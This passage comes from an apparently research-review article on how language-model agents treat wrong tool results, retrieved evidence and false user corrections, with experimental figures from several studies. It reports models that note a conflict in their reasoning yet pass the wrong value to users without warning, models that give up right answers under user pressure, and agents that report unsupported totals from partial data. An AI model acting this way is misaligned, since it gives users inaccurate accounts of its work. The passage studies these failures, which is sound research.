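The web search results of Yang and colleagues are harder to explain by support. A model asked to name the German chancellor would presumably give almost no probability to either "Teslan Fengrave" or "11", and the long invented name may well be the less probable string of tokens. Yet agents adopted invented answers more often than unrelated ones. If the reason is that an invented name is at least the right type of answer, then type matters for words much as a plausible range does for numbers. Support may therefore explain much of the deviation curve in arithmetic but less of it for names.

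### How firmly the law is established

The law comes from a single preprint, and all twelve models in it are open-weight. Researchers can calculate the prior weight only when they can read a model's probabilities, so the law remains a prediction for most commercial models. Some indirect evidence suggests that models differ in how far they move. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how scientific evidence changes a model's confidence in a hypothesis and found that the same 16 pieces of evidence moved Qwen3's log-odds about three times as far toward the truth as Claude Opus 5's. The test didn't separate the prior weight from the push, so it can't show whether Claude Opus 5 discounts its prior less.

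Kawada and Kellis scored the other possible answers as well and found that evidence for one value also pushes neighboring values, contrary to the law's simplest assumption. Showing a model 137, for example, also makes 138 more probable. The shown value received 31% to 60% of the total push. The truth gained up to 6.3 in some models, and other wrong values typically gained 0.9 to 3.0. The law is still a good approximation for whether the model adopts the shown value, but a poorer one for what it answers instead.

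A prior weight below 1 also doesn't prove a model is updating badly. If the model expects a tool's errors to be plausible, it should apply a smaller push to plausible values, as in the example of the calculator that often made one particular near miss. That would flatten the fitted line even for a perfect Bayesian. Kawada and Kellis also describe their support score as noisy, and noise in a predictor usually pulls a fitted slope toward zero, so the true weights may be higher than 0.20 to 0.65. Noise is a less likely explanation for the gap between tool returns and user sentences, because both estimates use the same support scores.

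At the same level of support, all nine models adopted a shown value more often on problems where their probability was spread over many answers. The law predicts the opposite, because a model that discounts its prior gives more weight to unlikely alternatives, so the shown value should face more competition on those problems. Kawada and Kellis attribute the higher adoption to difficulty, since models also seldom solve these problems and defer more on them.

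Finally, the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. A model that writes out 4 × 28 = 112 and then 112 + 15 has far more support for 127 by the end than when it first read the problem. An agent that works this way may therefore reject a wrong value that the same model would accept if it answered immediately. In that case, the support measured at the start would not predict its choice.

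## When does an unsure model defer, and is it right to?

Models accept more wrong tool values on questions they struggle with. This holds whether researchers measure difficulty by the token probability of the model's prior answer or by competence, the share of its unaided attempts that are correct. The two measures tend to correlate but are not the same, and whether the model is right to defer depends on which one its behavior follows.

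### Three meanings of "unsure"

In the earlier calculation, 4 × 13 − 12, the correct answer is 40 and the calculator returns 44. The table shows three invented states a model could be in before it sees that result.

| State | Confidence in its prior answer | Competence | Support for 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Unsure | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Sure and wrong | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

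A model that is sure and right has the same confidence as one that is sure and wrong. Before the tool returns a value, the first gives the wrong answer, 44, about 48 times less probability than the correct answer, 40. The second was already going to answer 44, so a correct return of 40 would face the same 48-to-1 disadvantage.

The three measures are linked because a model's probabilities add up to 1. If the model's favorite answer has a probability of 0.95, all the others share 0.05. If the favorite has 0.40, the others share 0.60, so a typical wrong value starts with more support. Part of the effect of being unsure should therefore come from this difference in support.

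Kawada and Kellis tested this by estimating the effect of competence on adoption with and without support in the fit. Including support shrank the competence effect by 28% to 56%, depending on the model. In two large Llama models that they kept out of the main fit, the effect shrank by 38% and 58%. Support therefore explains much of why models defer on hard questions, but not all of it. The rest could be a separate tendency to defer on difficult problems, or an artifact of noise in the support score.

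### How a near miss changes accuracy

Deferring matters mainly because it affects accuracy. Kawada and Kellis measured how often models solved arithmetic problems, first with no outside value and then with a near miss, which here was always the true answer plus 1. The models again answered without written working.

| Correct answers with no outside value | Correct answers after seeing a near miss |
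|---|---|
| 0.4% | 15.6% |
| 76.3% | 22.4% |
| 100% | 40.8% |

When the models could rarely find the answer on their own, a wrong tool value made them right more often. This is plausible because evidence for one number also makes nearby numbers more probable. If a model cannot estimate 4 × 28 + 15, for example, a tool value of 128 makes the numbers around it more probable, including the correct answer, 127.

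On problems the models always solved alone, the same kind of value made them lose 59 of every 100 correct answers. Their high competence protected them somewhat, but far less than a person would expect.

In eight of the nine models, near misses helped below a single level of competence and did harm above it. That level was lowest in Qwen3-4B, where near misses did harm once the model could solve more than 16% of attempts alone, and highest in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, at 47%. Correct values helped less as competence rose, and in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models they lowered accuracy once competence passed 55% to 66%. A consistent Bayesian with an accurate picture of the source would never expect extra information to lower its accuracy, so these models were using the values badly.

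### How reliable must a tool be?

These accuracies give a simple test of whether a tool is worth consulting. Let

- *r* be the tool's reliability, the probability that its value is correct
- *G* be the model's accuracy without the tool
- *P*₊ be its accuracy after seeing a correct value
- *P*₋ be its accuracy after seeing a wrong value

The tool is right a fraction *r* of the time and wrong the rest, so the model's accuracy with the tool is *rP*₊ + (1 − *r*)*P*₋. Consulting the tool pays if this is greater than *G*. Provided that *P*₊ is larger than *P*₋, rearranging gives

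$$r > \frac{G - P_-}{P_+ - P_-}$$

For the middle row of the table, *G* is 0.763 and *P*₋ is 0.224. If the model is right 95% of the time after seeing a correct value, the threshold is (0.763 − 0.224)/(0.95 − 0.224), or 0.74. A calculator that is right 80% of the time would raise the model's accuracy from 76% to 80%, and one that is right 70% would lower it.

For the model that is almost never right alone, *G* is smaller than *P*₋ and the threshold is negative, so even a calculator that was always off by one would help. For the model that is always right alone, the threshold is at least 1 because no tool can improve on a perfect score.

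A model that copied every tool value would have *P*₊ = 1 and *P*₋ = 0. Its threshold would equal *G*, so it should consult only tools more accurate than itself. A model that rejects some wrong values has a higher *P*₋ and can benefit from a tool less accurate than itself.

Kawada and Kellis estimated the threshold for problems that a model solved in 10% to 90% of attempts. At 10%, the threshold was below zero in eight of nine models. It rose with competence and eventually passed 1 in five models, at which point consulting any tool with near-miss errors would lower accuracy. So no fixed rule for when to consult a tool is best at every level of competence.

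Always consulting the tool is still the best simple rule. For a tool that is right 80% of the time, with problems spread evenly over the range, always consulting lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with choosing correctly each time. Never consulting lowered it by 18 to 35 points.

These thresholds apply to errors of exactly 1, which carry a useful clue about the answer. A tool that made the model's own typical mistakes would mislead it more often, which would lower *P*₋ and raise the threshold. Predictions of the near-miss thresholds, based on how the models treated other wrong values, were within about 0.06 for six models but off by 0.2 to 0.3 for the other three.

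### The case for deferring and the case against

Suppose a model would get half of 200 hard questions right alone. If it copies a tool that is right 95% of the time, it gets 190 right instead of 100. Deferring more when unsure is also consistent with Bayes' rule, because it takes less evidence to overturn a weak opinion than a strong one. So it is not a defect in itself that adoption falls as confidence rises.

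But the model also passes on all 10 of the tool's wrong values, and it has no information that distinguishes them from the other 190. On easier questions, it can sometimes detect a conflict between the tool's value and its own answer. Silent faults on hard questions get through because deferring is sensible there.

The argument for deferring also assumes that the tool stays reliable on hard questions. This is a fair assumption for a calculator but not for a sub-agent whose training is similar to the model's. Suppose a sub-agent is right on 95% of 800 easy questions but only 40% of 200 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but a model that would get 100 of the hard questions right on its own gets only 80 right by copying it.

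The threshold depends on *G*, the model's real accuracy, which the model can't observe, so at best it can act on its confidence. If it is confident but wrong, it will resist the tool when it most needs correcting, as *ClashEval*'s overconfident prior answers suggested. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones.

### Fact-checkers that are sure and wrong

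*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test called PAVE. Seven models judged claims from fact-checking collections as supported or refuted. Each model first judged every claim several times with no evidence. The researchers counted a model as sure of a claim if all its verdicts agreed, and as unsure otherwise.

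The models then judged the claims again with a retrieved document, which was genuine if the prior verdict was wrong and false if the verdict was right. GPT-4o had made the false documents from genuine evidence, either by swapping key names and other details or by changing the meaning. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of sure verdicts that were right.

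| Model | Kept a right verdict: sure | Kept a right verdict: unsure | Corrected a wrong verdict: sure | Corrected a wrong verdict: unsure | Sure verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% | 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 56.3% | 48.5% | 43.7% | 60.0% | 72% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.6% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 60.8% | 29.8% | 47.4% | 89% |
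| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 55.8% | 26.4% | 27.3% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 25.3% | 24.7% | 57.6% | 65% |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0% | 33.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 63% |

All seven models in this test corrected a wrong verdict less often when they were sure of it. Five also kept a right verdict more often when they were sure, though for Phi-4 the difference was under one point. On average, being sure made the models 17 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong verdict against genuine evidence, but only 8 points more likely to keep a right verdict against false evidence.

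The last column helps explain why this is harmful. Resisting the evidence when confident is a good policy only if confident verdicts are usually right, and verdicts that never changed across repeated runs were right only 54% to 89% of the time, on a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. Mistral-7B was right on only 15% of claims without evidence, far below chance, which suggests a problem with its replies or their scoring. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives a correction rate of 57.6% for unsure verdicts but also reports odds that imply about 26%. Using 26% would reduce the 17-point average to about 12 but wouldn't change its direction.

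Both patterns reversed on a second dataset of 3,000 public-health claims with more than two possible verdicts. Phi-4 kept 29.5% of its right verdicts when sure and 54.6% when unsure. It corrected 60.5% of its wrong verdicts when sure and 55.3% when unsure. Llama3-8B showed both reversals too. The researchers tested only these two models on the health claims, but the results still show that agreement between runs doesn't always predict resistance.

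The PAVE models also kept wrong answers against correct evidence much more often than the models in *ClashEval*, which did so only 4% to 7% of the time. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The *ClashEval* models could copy a value from the text, while the PAVE models had to work out whether a passage supported or refuted a claim, so some of their failures to correct a verdict may have been failures to understand the passage. Taking a number from a calculator is closer to the *ClashEval* task.

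Sun, Shang and colleagues then tried to use a model's stability to decide whether to trust its prior verdict or the evidence. Their method samples the probability of the answer "True" several times without the evidence and several times with it. For each set, it calculates

$$\text{instability} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H(p_i)$$

where *K* is the number of samples, *p̄* is their average, and *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain verdict and 1 for an even split. Two samples of 0.9 give an instability of 0. Samples of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5 and give 0.53. If the prior verdict is more stable by a set margin, the system keeps it, and otherwise it uses the verdict given with the evidence.

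With equal numbers of true and false documents, this method reached 57% to 63% accuracy across six models, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It was still the best or close to the best of the methods compared on five of the models. The stability of a model's verdict therefore helps only a little in deciding which source to believe.

### Confidence put into words

Like *ClashEval*, PAVE observed confidence but didn't control it, so sure and unsure claims may differ in other ways. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) avoids this problem with an experiment that changes only the wording of the model's earlier answer.

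The researchers collected wrong answers that four open-weight models had given to difficult research questions. They put each model's own wrong answer back into the conversation, worded as either a hedged guess ("My best guess is…, but I'm not sure") or a plain statement ("The answer is…"). The model then received the same passages with either wording.

When the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, the hedged guess reappeared in 58.6% of the replies that gave a definite answer, and the plain statement in 81.8%. When the passages held partial evidence, the figures were 29.5% and 53.2%. Even when the passages contained the correct answer, the plain statement lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron-3-Nano, by 16.1 percentage points compared with no earlier answer.

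These percentages exclude replies in which the model declined to answer, and the wording may have affected how often that happened. Still, the results show that stated confidence can make a model keep a wrong answer. An agent that writes "the answer is 44" before it calls a calculator might therefore be less likely to accept a correct result than one that writes "probably 44". This is a guess, because the experiment used passages instead of tool returns.

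An unsure model can decline to answer instead of deferring. When the passages didn't contain the answer, Gemma-4-31B declined in 57.8% of its replies and Nemotron declined in fewer than 1%.

A model that answers a question correctly may still give up the answer when a user disputes it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. A user then gave a false correction and pressed it for up to four turns. Of the eight small models run locally, Llama 3.2 3B passed the two-wording test on the most questions, but it gave up 300 of its 313 right answers. Qwen 3.5 9B gave up 159 of 287.

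The models may still have known the right answers. Dutta and colleagues followed up on 46 cases where Llama had given in, asking each question again. With the argument still in the conversation, the model answered 16 correctly. When they replaced the argument with a neutral exchange, it answered 42 correctly. A measure of competence taken before the conversation would not have captured the argument's effect on its answers. These rates don't carry over to tool returns, though, because repeated pressure from a user differs from a single wrong number.

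### Models that reason at length or hide their probabilities

Token probability is a poor measure of confidence for a model that reasons at length, because the probability of the final answer mostly reflects the last line of its reasoning, even if the earlier steps were shaky. Researchers also can't use this measure when a provider hides the probabilities.

Agreement between complete runs works in both cases. Sun, Shang and colleagues compared it with token probability on 500 claims, using GPT-4o-mini. The probabilities clustered near 1 when all five runs gave the same verdict and were more spread out when the runs disagreed, so the two measures agree reasonably well for a model that answers with a single word.

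The drawback is that this takes many runs. A model that gives its preferred verdict 90% of the time will give it three times in a row in 73% of cases, so with only three runs it would usually be counted as sure. It will give that verdict 20 times in a row in only 12% of cases. In a test with Llama3-8B, the share of claims counted as unsure stopped growing only after about 20 runs. For a model that reasons for several minutes per question, 20 runs may take too much compute.

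It also matters when confidence is measured, since an agent's confidence can change as it reasons before a tool call. Researchers could save the conversation just before the tool returns its value and sample several answers from that point. Dutta and colleagues already restart saved conversations this way to see what happens after a model accepts a false correction.

### Do error size and confidence interact?

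*ClashEval* left open whether confidence protects a model equally against small and large errors, and none of the experiments described here answers this directly. Kawada and Kellis included both error size and competence in one fit but didn't list an interaction between them. PAVE separates swapped details from changed meanings, and most models were worse at resisting changed meanings. However, the paper doesn't report that comparison separately for sure and unsure verdicts.

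We can extend the earlier estimates from Yang and colleagues' averages to their less plausible errors, again with correctness standing in for confidence.

| Planted error | Adoption when the model could answer alone | Estimated adoption when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Search: confusable real answer | 56.4% | 82% |
| Search: invented answer | 26.8% | 49% |
| Code: off by 1–100% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Code: off by 101–10,000% | 22.7% | 35% |

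Models adopted the less plausible search errors less often than the more plausible ones, by about 30 points on known questions and 33 on unknown ones. In the code task, they adopted larger errors less often than smaller ones, by about 11 and 12 points respectively. The effects of error size and confidence therefore seem roughly additive, but these figures are averages over 14 very different models.

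A crossed experiment would also have to be careful about its scale. The law from the previous section shows why. Suppose a confident model gives the truth a probability of 0.9 and an unsure one gives it 0.5. In both, a near miss gets a fifth of the remaining probability and a far value gets one part in 5,000. With a prior weight of 0.4, the adoption rates depend on how hard the evidence pushes:

| Push | Near miss: confident | Near miss: unsure | Far value: confident | Far value: unsure |
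|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 59% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 81% | 91% | 22% | 40% |

With the weaker push, confidence lowers adoption by 22 percentage points for the near miss and about 5 for the far value. With the stronger push, it lowers adoption by 10 points for the near miss and 18 for the far value. Yet the effect of confidence in log-odds is the same in all four comparisons. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether confidence reduces adoption more for near misses or far values, just because one used a tool that the model trusted more. Reporting log-odds alongside adoption rates would show whether the effect of confidence really differs between the two kinds of error.

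## Do models notice the wrong values they pass on?

An adoption rate counts final answers, so it can't show whether a model missed a wrong value or noticed it and used it anyway. Suppose a calculator returns 44 for 4 × 13 − 12 and the model answers "44". It may have seen nothing odd. Or it may have worked out 40 in its reasoning, remarked that the calculator disagreed, and given the user 44 without comment. Four events need separate measurements:

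| Event | In the example | Where researchers look |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | The model's internal state differs from its state after a correct return | Internal activations, extra tool calls |
| Stating | The model writes that 44 looks wrong | Reasoning text |
| Resisting | The final answer is not 44 | Adoption rate |
| Warning | The final answer tells the user that the calculator may be wrong | Final answer |

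A model can also resist a wrong value without mentioning it, so silence about an error doesn't prove that the model adopted it. In eight of Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's trials, a wrong value arrived after the first tool call. The agent never explicitly flagged the error but answered correctly all eight times. These trials came from only two problems.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

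Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind final answers that contained a plausible wrong value. A second language model marked whether the correct value appeared and whether the reasoning stated a conflict, meaning any remark that a tool result was wrong, suspicious or inconsistent with another belief or calculation.

| Model | Code runs with readable reasoning | Conflict stated, code | Correct value, code | Conflict stated, search | Correct value, search |
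|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 355 of 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 173 of 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 499 of 544 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 368 of 439 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 3 of 214 | 66.7% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 5 of 75 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

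Qwen3-30B gave a wrong value in 355 code runs, and in 259 of them it had first written down the correct one. It didn't warn the user in any of the 355. Inability to do the arithmetic can't explain most of these wrong answers. The instruction to use the executor may have made its result seem binding, and running the code again couldn't expose the error. Nearly every model made more calls when the executor's results were wrong than when they were right. Tao and Yin point out that a wrong answer can come from accepting the first result, from checking it against more bad evidence, or from finding the correction and still drawing the wrong conclusion.

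The GPT and Gemini figures are harder to interpret because the models' providers expose only summaries of the reasoning. A summary can omit doubts that appear in the full reasoning, so the low GPT rates don't show that such doubts were rare. The Gemini code rates come from three and five runs.

The conflict label is also broad, covering remarks about formatting, rounding and failed code. Three people labelled 403 search traces from the Qwen models, and their consensus was that about 16% of the conflicts marked by the judge were not conflicts. The researchers report no such check for the code traces. For those traces, mention of a correct value is firmer evidence than the conflict label, since it requires a specific number.

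The table covers only runs in which the model adopted the wrong value. If a model spotted 100 errors and rejected 80 of them, only the other 20 would appear. So the 87.9% for Qwen3-30B isn't the rate at which it notices wrong calculations. Of its 900 scheduled runs, it stated a conflict and still adopted the wrong value in 312, or 35%.

Models rarely warned users when they adopted a wrong value. Across all 14 models and every level of error in search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong value included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced 727 of the 1,085 warnings, all in search, where it warned users in about half of the answers that adopted a wrong value. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%. The rate is low partly because models can't warn users about errors they don't notice. But Qwen3-235B stated a conflict in 166 code runs where it adopted the wrong value, and it warned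 the user in only 12 of them.

### What a probe finds in the activations

A model might detect an error without mentioning it. To check, Yang and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads). They used activations recorded just after the code executor's first return.

The probes separated correct from corrupted returns almost perfectly, with AUROC scores of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random corrupted return as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

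A probe can identify corrupted values accurately even if the model doesn't treat them as errors. The researchers train the probe on returns labeled as corrupted or not, so it can use any difference that predicts the label. Half the planted values in the main test had a reversed sign, and multiplying a result by an arbitrary factor can add decimal places. If the probe's data had the same features, it might partly have learned to recognize odd-looking numbers.

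In a stronger test, called *steering*, the researchers took the average difference between the activations for corrupted and correct returns and added it to the model's activations while it was writing, to see whether its answers changed. This generally reduced adoption, so the difference has some connection to behaviour. But making a model less likely to use 44 doesn't give it the correct value, 40, and only Qwen3-30B, at a mild setting, also became clearly more accurate with corrupted returns. At the strongest setting, all three models lost accuracy even when the executor was right.

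Kawada and Kellis trained a classifier to tell wrong values with the correct last digit from those without it. It scored 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 on Gemma-4-E4B, against about 0.47 with shuffled labels. Steering along this difference raised Gemma's adoption of wrong values from 37% to 53% but left Llama's almost unchanged. Llama represented the distinction at least as clearly as Gemma did, but the distinction had no measurable influence on Llama's answer.

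### Rejected in one trial and used in another

Kawada and Kellis also compared what models reject with what they use, and the most striking comparison was on logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution assigns true or false to every letter so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

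Twelve models judged 2,287 wrong puzzle solutions, with room to write out their working. Eleven rejected at least 90% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In separate trials, the same models had to solve the puzzles after a user or tool had supplied those solutions. They adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected, including all of them for Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every solution it judged.

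Because the trials were separate, a model had no record of its verdict when it solved the puzzle, and it may never have checked the solution there. The result shows that models often don't run a check they can run, but it doesn't show that they knew the solution was wrong when they gave it. The Qwen traces in the code task are better evidence of such knowledge, because the doubt and the wrong answer occur in the same run.

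On physics and molecular biology problems, the researchers let twelve models write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering. Ten wrote a median of 33 tokens or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, which wrote more, adopted 93% of wrong values when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was in the shortest third, and 21% when it was in the longest third. The researchers didn't control the length of the working, so differences between problems may explain part of the drop from 45% to 21%.

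The high rejection rates may overstate how well the models can check solutions. Every solution in the check with written working was wrong, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. A separate test on individual conditions is fairer because it included both valid and invalid cases. Averaged over the two, accuracy was between 67% and 100% in eleven models and 53% in Llama-3.1-8B, so most had some ability to check. But a model that rejects a wrong solution may still be unable to correct it. Ministral-3B, for example, could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles alone.

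On the science problems, the adoption rate for values the model had rejected was within one percentage point of its rate for all wrong values in 34 of 42 combinations of model and task. A model's verdict in one trial therefore barely predicted whether it used the value in the other, although the two rates must be close wherever a model rejected nearly all wrong values. The exception was a task about the complementary strand of a DNA sequence, where a model can check each letter separately and models were measurably less likely to use a value they had correctly rejected.

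Asking a model after it answers whether a tool value was correct doesn't reliably show whether it noticed an error beforehand, because its verdict can change to match its answer. Before answering, Llama-3.1-8B called 58 of 60 wrong arithmetic values correct. It adopted 28 of them, and after answering it called only 29 correct. When the researchers altered its internal state so that it adopted none, its verdicts before answering stayed the same, but afterwards it called all 60 incorrect.

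### Errors with and without a message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested six models as agents on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar settings. Most of the 1,920 trials included one planted fault. Excluding the trials in which the planted fault never occurred left 1,694. A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

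Agents did so in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a well-formed wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked properly. These false alarms make 58.8% look better than it is. If agents raised them equally often after corrupted values, and independently of the corruption, the corruption itself was noticed in only about 44% of cases:

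$$\frac{58.8 - 26.8}{100 - 26.8} \approx 0.44$$

This correction is rough because the false alarms come from later in the task than most of the corrupted values. The 58.8% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%.

The three faults that came with a message were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. Agents noticed each in 91% to 92% of cases, although each requires a different response. The message seems to matter more than the severity of the fault.

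The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample of 92 trials. It saw only what the agent wrote, so it counted an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it as not noticing. Across all four faults, reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Some reasoning models may therefore have reacted to problems they didn't mention.

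Telling agents to check the result after every tool call didn't help. The two Claude models that received this instruction noticed wrong values 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% without it.

Noticing was also only weakly linked to success. For the same type of fault, agents that noticed a problem had 1.5 times the odds of leaving the files, accounts or bookings in the same state as in a run without faults. Adjusting for differences between models lowered this figure to 1.3, which could be due to chance. This measure of success misses many silent faults. For example, an agent that tells the user a wrong bank balance can still count as successful because it leaves the account unchanged.

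### When there is nothing to compare the value with

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tracked agents from the first faulty tool result to the final answer. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with real files and databases across 2,100 runs, each with a scheduled fault. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

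The researchers call this fabrication, their label for any answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value. But the agent added correctly, so this case is closer to accepting a silent fault than to inventing a value. Fabrications followed 38.3% of the faults that returned partial data and 15.3% of those that denied access to a file. In 78.1% of the runs where access was denied, the agent admitted that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

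The 38.3% figure may be too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault occurred, it changed nothing in the return. If all the wrong answers came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

Another test changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the timing of the fault fixed. Models answered wrongly after 35.2% of partial results, 19.8% of empty results and 16.0% of explicit refusals. The gap between partial results and refusals was larger for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) than for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

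Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents accept degraded data the first time they receive it, which they call "silent ingestion". After receiving partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. This fits their account but doesn't prove it, because an agent that noticed the problem might have turned to another source, and repeating the call would have returned the same bad data.

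Their other results support the account better. When they removed the agents' written reasoning, wrong answers after partial data rose from 38% to 52%, which suggests that writing out their reasoning helped agents catch some of the gaps. An instruction never to make up missing data lowered wrong answers across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%. After partial data, however, wrong answers rose from 38% to 40%, which fits the account because agents can't report a gap they haven't noticed.

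A second, stronger model that supervised the agents had the same difficulty. It cut wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% after partial data. It started supervising only after an error appeared, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs scheduled to receive partial data. Checking that the reported numbers came from the tool's output didn't help much either, because a total of the received rows also comes from that output.

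These failures differ from the Qwen code runs. An agent with a calculator can work out its own answer, so it may notice that the tool's result conflicts with it and still accept the wrong value, but an agent that receives half a table may have no other total to compare with its own.

### Does noticing depend on error size?

Models might notice large errors far more often than small ones, even where they accept both at nearly the same rate. No study described here shows whether this is true.

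The traces from Yang and colleagues cover only runs in which the error was plausible and the model adopted it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* does not break its results down by error size. Sun and colleagues' prompt asked models for an accept-or-reject verdict, so their task can't show what models notice unprompted.

The published counts allow one small comparison of warning rates. Qwen3-235B with thinking warned the user in 12 of the 173 code runs (6.9%) in which it adopted an error of up to 100%. Subtracting these from its totals for all code errors leaves 5 warnings in 88 runs (5.7%) for larger errors. These rates show no sign that larger errors brought more warnings, but the counts are tiny and exclude every error the model rejected.

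A proper test would plant errors of several sizes, include correct values to measure false alarms, and code the reasoning in every run for stated conflicts, whether or not the model adopted the value. Comparing the rates of stated conflict and adoption at each error size could then show how often doubts fail to change the answer. For example, a model might state a conflict in 20% of runs with a 10% error and 80% of runs with a tenfold error, while adoption fell only from 55% to 45%. At least 25% of runs with the tenfold error would then contain both a stated conflict and the wrong answer, since 80% and 45% add up to 125%. With the 10% error, there might be no overlap.

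## Which silent faults would go unnoticed in use, and what would catch them?

Researchers plant errors that are easy to measure, such as a number multiplied by 1.1. In use, a tool might return a wrong value because a price list is out of date, a query picks up the row below the right one, or one system works in miles and another in kilometres. The cause usually determines how large the error is and whether the model has anything to compare the value with.

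The deviations in this table are rough estimates, except for the missing filter, which researchers have measured.

| Fault | Usual deviation | Could the model know better? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated price | A few per cent, more after a long gap | Rarely, because the old price was once right |
| Neighbouring row | Anything, but often within a factor of ten | Only if the return includes the row's label |
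| Miles read as kilometres | A factor of 1.6 | For well-known distances |
| Thousandfold unit error | A factor of 1,000 | Usually, from the plausible range |
| Missing filter | A factor of 1.6 to 691 in ten public services | Rarely |
| Flipped sign | Twice the value | When only one sign makes sense |
| Wrong entity of the right type | Any size, or none if the answer is a name | For public facts |

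A model has little to check a value against if the value is private, such as a shop's sales last Tuesday, or changed after the model's training ended. It can check a short sum by redoing it, but it can't do that for a total over a million rows.

Faults that are usually easy to notice can be hard to notice in some contexts. A price of −$400 is clearly wrong, but a bank balance of −$400 is plausible because accounts can be overdrawn. A thousandfold error is obvious in a person's weight but may not be in a company's accounts, which sometimes list amounts in thousands.

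*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of wrong-entity errors, using files instead of tool returns. Ten bioinformatics tasks had decoy files beside the right ones, and the agent used the decoy in two. The agent noticed corrupted input files in seven of the ten.

### What real services return

Agents get much of their data through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data from another. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs with plausible mistakes. They asked each API for a filtered count, such as the number of human genes, then repeated the request with the filter's name slightly wrong.

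Ten of the 15 APIs ignored the misnamed filter, reported success and returned the count of all records. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Three APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that the researchers could test sent fewer records per page than requested without any warning. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these faults.

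The researchers then gave seven open-weight models documentation with one wrong filter name and asked them to count records in nine of these databases. This table compares the overcount in the first test with the share of wrong answers in the second.

| Database | Overcount | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (molecules) | 691 times | 100% |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 83 times | 80% |
| A preprint archive | 67 times | 71% |
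| NCBI gene | 24 times | 86% |
| Europe PMC (medical papers) | 19 times | 91% |
| Zenodo (research files) | 4 times | 100% |
| DataCite (datasets) | 3 times | 97% |
| GBIF (species records) | 3 times | 94% |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 1.6 times | 89% |

The share of wrong answers shows no clear relation to the size of the error. A 691-fold error misled the models at least as often as a 1.6-fold one. This comparison is rough, because the overcounts come from single test queries, while the models answered five questions per database.

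The researchers found the same thing with a catalogue of 400 invented records, where they controlled the fault and no model could have learned the counts in training. The models gave wrong counts in 88.9% of runs when every count was one too high, 89.7% when the catalogue dropped a filter, and 92.9% when it never reported more than five records. Models therefore seem to accept small errors more often than large ones only when they have some idea of the answer, so this tendency may disappear for private data.

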